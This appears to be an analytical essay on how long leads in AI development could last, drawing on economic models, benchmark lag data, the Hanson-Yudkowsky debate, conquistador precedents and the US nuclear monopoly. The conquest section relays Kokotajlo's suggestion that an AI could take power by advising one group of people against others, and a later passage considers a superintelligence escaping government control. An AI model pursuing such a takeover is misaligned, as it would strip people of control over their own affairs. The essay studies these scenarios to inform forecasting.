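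The ranges for β and ρ also make a growing lead more likely. Sytsma let both vary from 0 to 1 because neither has any precedent. When technology diffuses, the product λxλz cannot exceed about 0.11 and is usually much smaller. If hardware were plentiful, the lead would grow in about 86% of the draws in which λx is negative. In RAND's simulations, diffusion rarely closes the gap unless hardware is also scarce.

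### No threshold and no ceiling

The model is linear, so doubling every gap doubles the speed at which each one changes. Linearity makes the model easy to solve, but it also rules out the thresholds that matter when two species exclude each other or two technologies compete for adopters. The initial size of a lead therefore doesn't determine whether it lasts, since even a 1% lead grows if the conditions favour growth and even a thousandfold lead eventually disappears if they don't.

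The length of the head start therefore affects only when a hundredfold gap arrives. Suppose the gap grows by 30% a year. A leader that begins 65% ahead is a hundred times ahead after about seven years. One that begins only 1% ahead needs a little over 20 years, so it gets there just after RAND's simulation ends. That is why longer head starts produced more hundredfold gaps without changing how often the lead shrank. The simulations cannot show how long a head start must be to become permanent, because in this model its length doesn't affect whether the lead lasts.

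The model also puts no limit on a growing lead. If λx is 0.50 and nothing else matters, a leader that is 65% ahead will have technology more than 10^32 times as good as its follower's after ten years. Real leaders run into scarce resources and problems that get harder to solve, while their followers have more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that catching up may get easier as the gap widens. Including this effect in the model would make growing leads less common, and some that now grow without limit would settle at a large but finite size.

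Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the follower in more detail. The follower advances through its own research and by copying about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. If it is six months behind when the leader stops, it needs twelve months to catch up, because it copies less each month as the gap shrinks. Gan took both figures from an earlier scenario and chose the copying rate to match them, so the twelve months is an assumption of the model.

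The model is more informative about what changes the delay. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. Even if the follower has less, the delay falls to 5.7 months when both sides add computing power during a two-year pause, although the gap between their AI systems stays the same. Gan's model is meant for studying agreements to pause AI development, but it also suggests that a lead in AI systems is worth much less if the rival has the hardware to use what it learns.

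### Income is not military power

A country with a hundred times its rival's income would have an enormous advantage in any long war. Sytsma calculates that if such a leader spent 10% of its income on hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's entire annual output. But Sytsma writes in a summary for RAND that the model covers income gaps, not military or geopolitical power. The model also leaves out alliances and other countries.

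The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times North Korea's, but both countries' nuclear weapons stop the United States from dictating to them. A hundredfold income gap would not by itself remove that deterrent.

An economic lead might pay for technology that could undermine nuclear deterrence. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could allow a country to disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation, which no nuclear power has been able to do for decades. Few people are well placed to judge this. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that AI experts generally lack expertise in nuclear deterrence, while nuclear experts are not entirely up to date on AI.

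The follower also has time to act, because a hundredfold gap typically takes a decade or more to develop in RAND's simulations. A nuclear-armed country that saw itself falling behind could threaten the leader long before then. Like RAND's model, Davidson's deliberately leaves this possibility out, so both describe how far a leader could pull ahead if its rivals never tried to stop it by force.

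## How long leads in AI have lasted so far

RAND's simulations began with head starts of three months to two years. Real leads in AI have so far been near the short end of that range. In late 2026, the best models that anyone can download were about three to seven months behind the best commercial ones, depending on the test. The company in first place has also changed several times since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

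Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers it learns during training), so anyone with enough computing power can run or modify it. People can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States.

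### How to count the months

A lag in months is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The scores are from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

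| Open-weight model | Developer | Year | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a follower releases something better. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each model is two months behind the leader at launch. The follower's lag then varies between two and six months and averages four. Figures from launch days therefore make followers look closer than they usually are.

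The lag also doesn't measure how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The follower might gain those nine points in three months or need a year, depending on how hard they are to gain, which can't be determined from a measure of past progress.

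A bigger problem is that these comparisons cover only public models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Outsiders rarely know when a laboratory finished a model. If the leader finishes its model three months before release and the follower finishes one month before, the true lag is two months longer than the public one.

The measured lag also depends on the test. The research organisation Epoch AI found the best open-weight models about four months behind on its Epoch Capabilities Index in the first months of 2026, but its *Open-weight models* reports longer lags in cyber capabilities and in reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested cyber capabilities, and the upper end of its estimate is similar, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis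 finds* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks models can complete.

| What the test measures | Date of estimate | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities (AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
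| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Developers can also tune their models for well-known public tests, and open-weight models tend to be further behind on tests with secret questions. A developer's published results for its own model need particular care. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, but Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish.

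### Is the gap closing?

Estimates disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight models are catching up faster in each new period of language model development. It divides this history into early scaling, reasoning models and agents. At the start of each period, one laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, which others then work out and copy. In each new period, open-weight developers took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the previous one.

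Both findings could be true, because they measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match the first model of each period, while Epoch AI compares followers with a frontier that has kept moving. If followers copy a breakthrough twice as fast but leaders also improve on it twice as fast, the followers may never get closer to the frontier.

A forecast from June 2026 shows how easily a trend can mislead. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap between open models and the frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index, and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted this result and repeated the exercise with 18 benchmarks. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests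 had grown moderately. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on a different index from the same company.

Mozilla's figures imply that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. Open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But a few recent releases can change such growth estimates a lot, so this is weak evidence that the gap will close.

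The lead has been roughly stable in months since 2024, but the same number of months now represents a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so a four-month lead now represents nearly as much progress as an eight-month lead did before then.

### Changes at the top

First place among the leading American companies has changed hands at least four times since 2022. OpenAI was clearly ahead after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or passed it on many tests in the first half of 2024, and OpenAI regained the lead with its first reasoning models later that year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, and Anthropic's models led in 2026. By this count, no company stayed in front for as long as a year and a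 half, but a different choice of tests would give a different count, since some of these leads were within the margin of error.

New methods explain some of these changes. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that this allowed it to overtake its rivals. Anthropic's rate did not increase then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, allowing Anthropic to overtake OpenAI. On this reading, the leader is often the company that most recently learned to use an important method, much as a new generation of technology lets later entrants overtake a market pioneer.

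Companies have stayed near the front longer than they have stayed first. The same three American companies have taken turns leading these general indexes, and no open-weight developer has yet led one. A small group's advantage over everyone else may therefore last longer than any member's lead over the rest of the group.

### A tie and a twofold gap

*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis, which computer scientists proposed in 1999, is that no algorithm can solve the logic problem 3-SAT without its running time increasing exponentially as the problem grows. Anthropic dated its model's core discovery to 16 October.

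If a result that had escaped researchers for 27 years came within reach of two companies at almost the same time, neither can have been far ahead in this kind of mathematics. The evidence is less precise than the matching dates suggest, because companies choose when to announce their work. Both were also likely to try a problem this famous. Neither company gained a useful tool from the result. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

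Results on the Remote Labor Index appear to show the opposite. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. Succeeding about twice as often would matter a great deal to a customer who wants freelance work done.

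The difference is much less striking when measured in months. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. The top score rose to 41.3% in a little over a year, which is about four doublings, or one roughly every three months. At that rate, a twofold gap is a lead of about three months. If scores instead rose by the same number of points each month, the lead is about six and a half months. Both figures are well within the range of ordinary leads in AI.

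Anthropic's table also showed about 21% for its own Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic therefore had a model on each side of the gap, so much of the gap was a difference between particular models.

### How followers catch up

The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), which AsiaOne published. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

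Distillation saves computing power because a team can compute a difficult answer once and reuse it. But it passes on only selected skills from the stronger model, and the student model still needs computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A follower that relied on it entirely could stay close behind the leader but would have nothing to copy once it caught up.

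It is unclear how much of the recent catching up comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the American government wants to restrict distillation and Chinese companies want credit for their own work.

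Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in December 2026, so American developers who want a model they can modify have a reason to choose a Chinese one.

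Published research and departing employees spread methods that a model's outputs may not reveal, even when a company keeps its model weights secure. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within five years it had overtaken OpenAI on several measures. Researchers who had worked on Meta's Llama models helped found the French company Mistral in 2023 and soon released strong open-weight models.

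Training a strong model may also take less computing power than outsiders had thought. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records. Running at 40% of their top speed, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do that many operations in about four months. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that this undermines plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large clusters of chips.

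A follower would still have to know how to use the chips as efficiently as Anthropic does. If better algorithms explain most of the progress, a lead depends heavily on secrets. Those secrets could keep a rival with plenty of chips behind for some time, but a single leak could end that advantage.

### What could make a lead longer

Computing power may give leaders a more durable advantage in research than in training. A laboratory runs many experiments for each model it releases, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower can copy the method that worked without repeating the failed experiments, but it needs to run its own experiments to get ahead.

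AI systems that do research could widen the gap further if the leader's systems are better than its rivals'. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is a poor measure of progress, because a laboratory can write much more of it without learning much more, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on research itself. It estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

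Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's true share is below half. The argument uses a model in which the speed of progress depends on both research labour and the computing power available for experiments:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

A laboratory needs about 3.5 times as much labour to double its speed if its computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if its computing power also doubles. A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy them more computing power, so Tadepalli thinks METR credited AI with some of the progress that came from the extra chips.

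Nostalgebraist offers another explanation, that Anthropic was late to adopt the training methods behind OpenAI's acceleration in 2024. If so, Anthropic's faster progress shows a follower catching up, and it would be weak evidence about whether a leader can use AI to pull away.

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published this measure for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. This could mean that AI has begun to speed up research dramatically, or that two years of delayed improvements arrived together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests the second explanation and points out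 that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years.

General capability indexes have also accelerated much less than the sevenfold acceleration in loss. Pretraining loss leaves out later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes one possible reason METR has proposed for this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

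A leader could also protect its position by keeping its best models private. Rivals could not then distil them, and the leader could still use them for research. The lag between public models might stay at three months while the actual lag grew. But the leader would give up revenue, and its staff could still take what they know to a competitor.

### ChatGPT's head start

ChatGPT attracted an estimated 100 million users in its first two months. It was the first chatbot of its kind to reach a mass market, though earlier chatbots existed. Four years later it still has a very large audience, although Radar Digital reports that OpenAI faces questions about its count of 1.2 billion users.

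ChatGPT's share of the market has fallen even as its number of users has grown. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received about 87% of visits to AI chatbot websites at the start of 2025 and about 65% a year later. Google gained the most, with Gemini's share rising from about 6% to more than 20%. Google could promote Gemini through its search engine and Android phones, which already had billions of users. These figures only approximate market share because they exclude use through apps and assistants built into other products.

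OpenAI lost its lead among businesses much sooner. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that OpenAI received 50% of companies' spending on access to language models in 2023 but only 27% in 2025. Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it isn't neutral. But Anthropic's rise continued in 2026, largely because of demand for coding and other work by agents, and Cloutier and colleagues put its revenue at more than $65 billion a year by August.

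Switching costs probably explain why OpenAI held on to consumers longer than it held on to business customers. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has saved conversations and a habit, and may not notice that a rival scores a few points higher on a benchmark. A software company can often send the same request to several models and compare the results. Even so, OpenAI's four years at the top of the consumer market aren't unusual, since pioneers in product categories that began after the Second World War typically led for five years.

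Open-weight models add to the pressure on both companies. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs such models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day by August 2026. That was twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled in March. The comparison leaves out ChatGPT and five months of growth at OpenAI, and companies usually earn less per token from open-weight models. But it shows that many customers will accept a model that is a few months behind if it costs less.

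### When AI does most of the research

All of these leads come from a period in which people did some of the work of AI research. People still choose many of the problems and interpret the results, and competing laboratories have often used much the same public tools. A laboratory four months behind usually has tools only somewhat worse than the leader's.

That could change if a leader passes Bostrom's crossover while its rival still relies mainly on people to improve its AI. Past lags would then be a poor guide to how fast the rival could catch up.

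Whether the leader would keep accelerating is uncertain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as moderate evidence that AI research could speed itself up, because better models seem to have added much more research labour than Davidson expected. But Davidson also thinks that a shortage of computing power could limit the effect and that some algorithms may be discoverable only at larger scales. A twofold acceleration at one company is too small to show what would happen at ten times today's pace.

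Followers' public models have stayed a few months behind the leader's while AI has taken over more of the research work, which is some evidence that partial automation does not by itself let a leader pull further ahead. But during this period followers could buy access to many of the leader's best tools or train on their outputs. If the leader automated its research with models it never released, followers could do neither.

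## Whether evidence from species and companies applies to AI

Past leads are a good guide to the future only if AI that does most of its own research follows the same patterns. The economist Robin Hanson thinks forecasters should start from such patterns, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can improve itself would break them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

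### Forecasting from the past

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools are so good at improving one another that it keeps them secret until it can take over most industries. The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build ever better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

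Hanson's forecast was dramatic, although *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting a gradual revolution. He counted four occasions when growth sped up sharply, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that another such change could leave the economy doubling every week to month, but he doubted that one project would keep the gains. When early humans evolved better brains, chimpanzees had no way to adopt them. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, and Hanson thought this was mainly because people could copy one another.

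Hanson's best argument is that forecasters should rely on ideas that have already worked in familiar cases, where there is plenty of evidence to test them against. It is easy to invent a theory that fits a single unprecedented event, and nobody can check that theory until the event happens.

### When the cause of a pattern changes

Yudkowsky accepts that past cases are the best guide to some questions, such as how late a building project will finish. But he argues that a pattern may not survive a change in whatever produces it. His example is Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every 18 months. Human engineers produced that trend without their brains getting faster, so it might not hold if faster minds did the work.

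Suppose chip engineers ran on the chips they designed. The first doubling in speed would take 18 months. The engineers would then think twice as fast, so the second would take nine months and the third four and a half. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, because chips have physical limits and research can stall. But decades of steady progress cannot show whether Moore's law depends on calendar time or on how long engineers have spent thinking.

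Hanson replied that dozens of factors affect growth and usually add up to a steady exponential. A model that includes only two factors that speed each other up, and leaves out diminishing returns, can easily predict infinite growth. A real feedback loop would have to be much stronger than everything that slows it down.

Yudkowsky's best reply was to ask how anyone could have predicted human civilisation using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly argues that past economic trends would be little help in predicting life after a 100-megaton bomb exploded. But if past patterns don't apply to AI, that makes it uncertain who would win and gives no reason to expect the leader to.

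### How the 2008 arguments have fared

Hanson guessed that computer copies of individual human brains would arrive before AI that people program directly. Nobody has made such a copy, and AI has advanced by other methods.

Yudkowsky expected AI systems with different designs to have great difficulty sharing what they had learned, which would keep the gains inside one project. But developers train models on the outputs of their rivals' models. He also said it would count against his view to some degree if researchers pushed an AI smoothly towards average human ability without it taking off on its own. Progress so far looks more like that than like a sudden takeoff, although AI now does a growing share of the research. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning became capable and general sooner than he had argued to Hanson.

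But Yudkowsky was right to doubt that AI would consist of many specialised systems, since the leading models are general-purpose. Neither side's record of predictions is good enough to settle the argument about method.

Hanson has kept looking for familiar comparisons. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would understand the problem better later. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him comparing fears of AI with older fears that immigrants or young people would change a society's traditions.

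### Six differences between species, companies and AI developers

We can use past evidence without assuming that AI will behave exactly like a plant or a carmaker. In 2008, Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far a winner pulls ahead, including leaks of information, shared standards and competition law. The table compares six such factors.

| Feature | Species | Companies | AI developers and governments | Effect on an AI lead |
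|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can copy the leader | Rarely | Often | Often, unless the leader keeps its models private | Shorter than among species; similar to companies |
| The leader can improve itself | Slowly, by evolving | By reinvesting profits and experience | Each model can help to build the next | Longer than in either, if the feedback is strong |
| The leader can attack rivals or deny them resources | Both | It can lawfully deny resources, but not use force | States can do both | Could be much longer or much shorter |
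| Outside rules restrain the leader | No | Yes | Companies, yes; powerful states, only weakly | Shorter for a company than for a state |
| Shocks reset competition | From frequent fires to rare mass extinctions | When technology or demand changes | New training methods every year or two | Shorter |
| Latecomers start with better technology | Not usually | Often | Often, but the leader can adopt it too | Shorter than among species; perhaps longer than among companies |

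The ecological evidence probably overstates how long an AI lead would last, because AI developers can copy useful parts of a rival's design and plants cannot. Bacteria can pick up genes from other species, but not a rival's whole design. Early arrivals sometimes even help later ones. Stroud and colleagues describe strains of powdery mildew that infect a plant's leaves more easily if another strain got there first. An AI leader similarly helps its followers when it sells access to a model whose outputs they can use to train their own. If it keeps the model to itself, it becomes more like a species that rivals cannot copy.

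**Self-improvement** is the strongest reason to expect AI leads to last longer than ordinary ones. Companies already use their products to improve those products, as Engelbart did, so a feedback loop alone isn't enough. It has to be strong enough to outpace copying, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate suggests that it wasn't yet.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities, which depend on how smooth progress is and whether developers share technology. If progress is smooth enough, no developer can dominate, even without sharing. If it is somewhat steeper, one developer will dominate unless developers share. If it contains sudden jumps, one developer may be able to take over even after years of sharing. He thought AI belonged in the third group. The close competition of the past few years is evidence against that for today's AI, but it doesn't rule out a later jump.

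Species that arrive first can directly harm their rivals. Early flour beetles eat their rivals' eggs, and nectar bacteria make a flower too acidic for yeast. A company can sign up the best supplier but cannot legally destroy a competitor's factory. States can both deny rivals resources, by restricting chip exports, and use force, by attacking data centres. This could make a short lead permanent, an effect that would not show up in market evidence. But followers can also sabotage the leader, and they have the most reason to do so when they think they are about to lose. Hanson warned that expecting others to treat a technology as a total war can be enough to start one.

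Competition law can break up a dominant AI company, and a government can take it over. Carl Shulman very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a company in private hands. A company's lead might then become a state's lead, with fewer rules to restrain it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to this problem and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

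New methods are shocks that have repeatedly let a different AI company take first place. They make long leads less likely while anyone might discover the next one. If the leader's AI became much better than everyone else at finding new methods, most shocks would come from the leader and would no longer help followers overtake it.

A new AI developer can buy newer chips and start from better published methods, as later entrants in other markets often do. An established carmaker may be stuck with old factories, but an established AI company replaces its models every few months and can run the new ones on the same chips. Starting late is therefore probably less of an advantage in AI than in most durable goods.

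Overall, these differences make ecological evidence too favourable to an AI leader on copying and shocks, and market evidence too unfavourable on self-improvement and possibly on force. They don't cancel out neatly, because a strong enough self-improvement loop could outweigh all the other differences, while a weak one would change little.

### Conquest as a comparison

Someone who worries about world domination might object that the right comparison is conquest, not plants or soap brands. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this case in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, arguing that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region without an overwhelming lead in technology.

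| Leader | Initial force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons in 1519 | The Aztec empire of several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The larger Inca empire | Captured the emperor at once; Spain controlled the region by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers, from 1506 | Wealthier states around the Indian Ocean | Took several strategic ports by 1513 |

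Cortés won with far more than 500 men. By the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spanish were roughly 1% of the army or less. They later betrayed those allies and ruled them too. Pizarro exploited a civil war and governed for a time through a captive emperor. Kokotajlo thinks experience and diplomatic skill mattered as well as better weapons. He suggests that an AI could gain power similarly, by advising one group of people against the others until it was effectively in charge.

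These cases are good evidence that a conqueror doesn't need to start with more resources than everyone else combined. They also show that a temporary advantage can bring lasting control. The Incas' later rebellion wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital.

These victories are much weaker evidence about how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo started with two famous ones and looked for a third, which he found the same morning. He replies that three such victories from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence, and that the Spanish had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. A fair estimate of the success rate would have to include failed expeditions like his.

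Disease is another problem. One reader objected that smallpox and other European diseases had devastated the Aztecs and Incas, and that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew that qualification after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. His best reply is that Afonso succeeded without help from disease. But Afonso's case also involved the least conquest. He wanted ports, not whole empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

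The Aztecs had only two years to understand an enemy they had never heard of. AI rivals watch each other constantly, use similar technology and often know roughly how far behind they are. A surprise attack is still possible, but the leader probably can't count on its rivals knowing as little as the Aztecs did.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States never used its four-year nuclear monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, perhaps by choice. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 but conflicted with a powerful American ideal of never striking first.

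*The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the late 1940s, suggests that the United States may also have been unable to mount an effective atomic attack. The country had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble each bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack late that year, no crew hit its target. Crews typically missed by about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

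American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, or two by some estimates. They did not expect an atomic campaign to defeat the Soviet Union without a ground war. These assessments make it doubtful that the atomic monopoly gave the United States a decisive military advantage for most of the period, though Bostrom thought it might have. The United States had 170 bombs by 1949, more than three times as many as the year before, so the monopoly ended just as it was becoming more useful.

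The monopoly still had some influence. Soviet leaders withdrew their troops from Iran, dropped their demands on Turkey and gave up on occupying part of Japan. Although they blockaded West Berlin in 1948, they accepted defeat rather than escalate when the Americans found a way around it. According to the chapter, some of this caution came from fear of the bomb, though there is little direct evidence of how that fear affected decisions about Berlin.

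The nuclear monopoly has the opposite weakness to the conquistadors as evidence, because it is a single case that people choose for its fame. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare it with superintelligence, and *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) warns that nuclear history presents severe problems of method. The choice of a famous case is less worrying because none of the six technologies in Bostrom's comparison led to domination either. But all six involved the same two countries, so they are not independent tests.

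Two differences could make an AI monopoly more dangerous than the nuclear one. First, advanced AI might speed up the design of better bombs and the building of more aircraft, which a bomb cannot do. Second, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that nuclear weapons need human operators, while a superintelligence would act autonomously. If a government lost control of a superintelligence, the government's reluctance to strike first would offer no protection.

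### How much should the record of pioneers change a forecast?

A forecaster can give some weight to both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. *My AI Opinions*, a set of forecasts from June 2026, gives some probability to the view based on past cases, even though its author leans toward expecting faster change. The same approach works for estimating how long a lead will last. The numbers below are illustrative, except for the starting estimate that about one in ten market pioneers still leads decades later.

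Suppose Maria thinks that AI differs from ordinary markets in one important way, because self-improvement might protect the leader. She calls the chance of this q. If she is right, she gives the first developer of advanced AI a 70% chance of still leading decades later. If she is wrong, its chance is the same as an ordinary pioneer's. Before reading any research on pioneers, she assumed that this was 50%. Her forecast was therefore

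q × 70% + (1 − q) × 50%

When she learns that the ordinary rate is closer to 10%, she replaces the 50% and leaves the rest alone:

| q, the chance that self-improvement protects the leader | Forecast before | Forecast after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 16% | −36 |
| 30% | 56% | 28% | −28 |
| 60% | 62% | 46% | −16 |
| 90% | 68% | 64% | −4 |

The record of pioneers should therefore change her mind a lot if she thinks AI is probably like other technologies, but hardly at all if she is almost certain that it isn't. But she needs a reason for her value of q other than the intuition that made her expect the leader to win. The result also depends on the base rate. With the critics' figure of one in three for companies that were first to compete on a large scale, a q of 30% would give 44% instead of 28%.

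Now suppose she decides that self-improvement protects a leader only if rivals also can't copy it. She gives the leader a 70% chance if both conditions hold, 25% if one does and 10% if neither does. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of strong self-improvement and a 40% chance of effective secrecy, and that they are independent, both hold 12% of the time and exactly one holds 46% of the time. Her forecast is

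12% × 70% + 46% × 25% + 42% × 10% ≈ 24%

The two conditions may not be independent, since a developer whose AI does most of its research has more reason to keep that AI private. If both conditions held 25% of the time, and the probability of each one stayed the same, the forecast would rise to 28%.

These are forecasts of staying ahead, not of dominating the world. If only one in five lasting leaders could dominate its rivals, a 28% chance of a lasting lead would imply about a 6% chance of domination by that route. Maria would have to add to that the chance that a leader uses a brief lead to stop its rivals by force.

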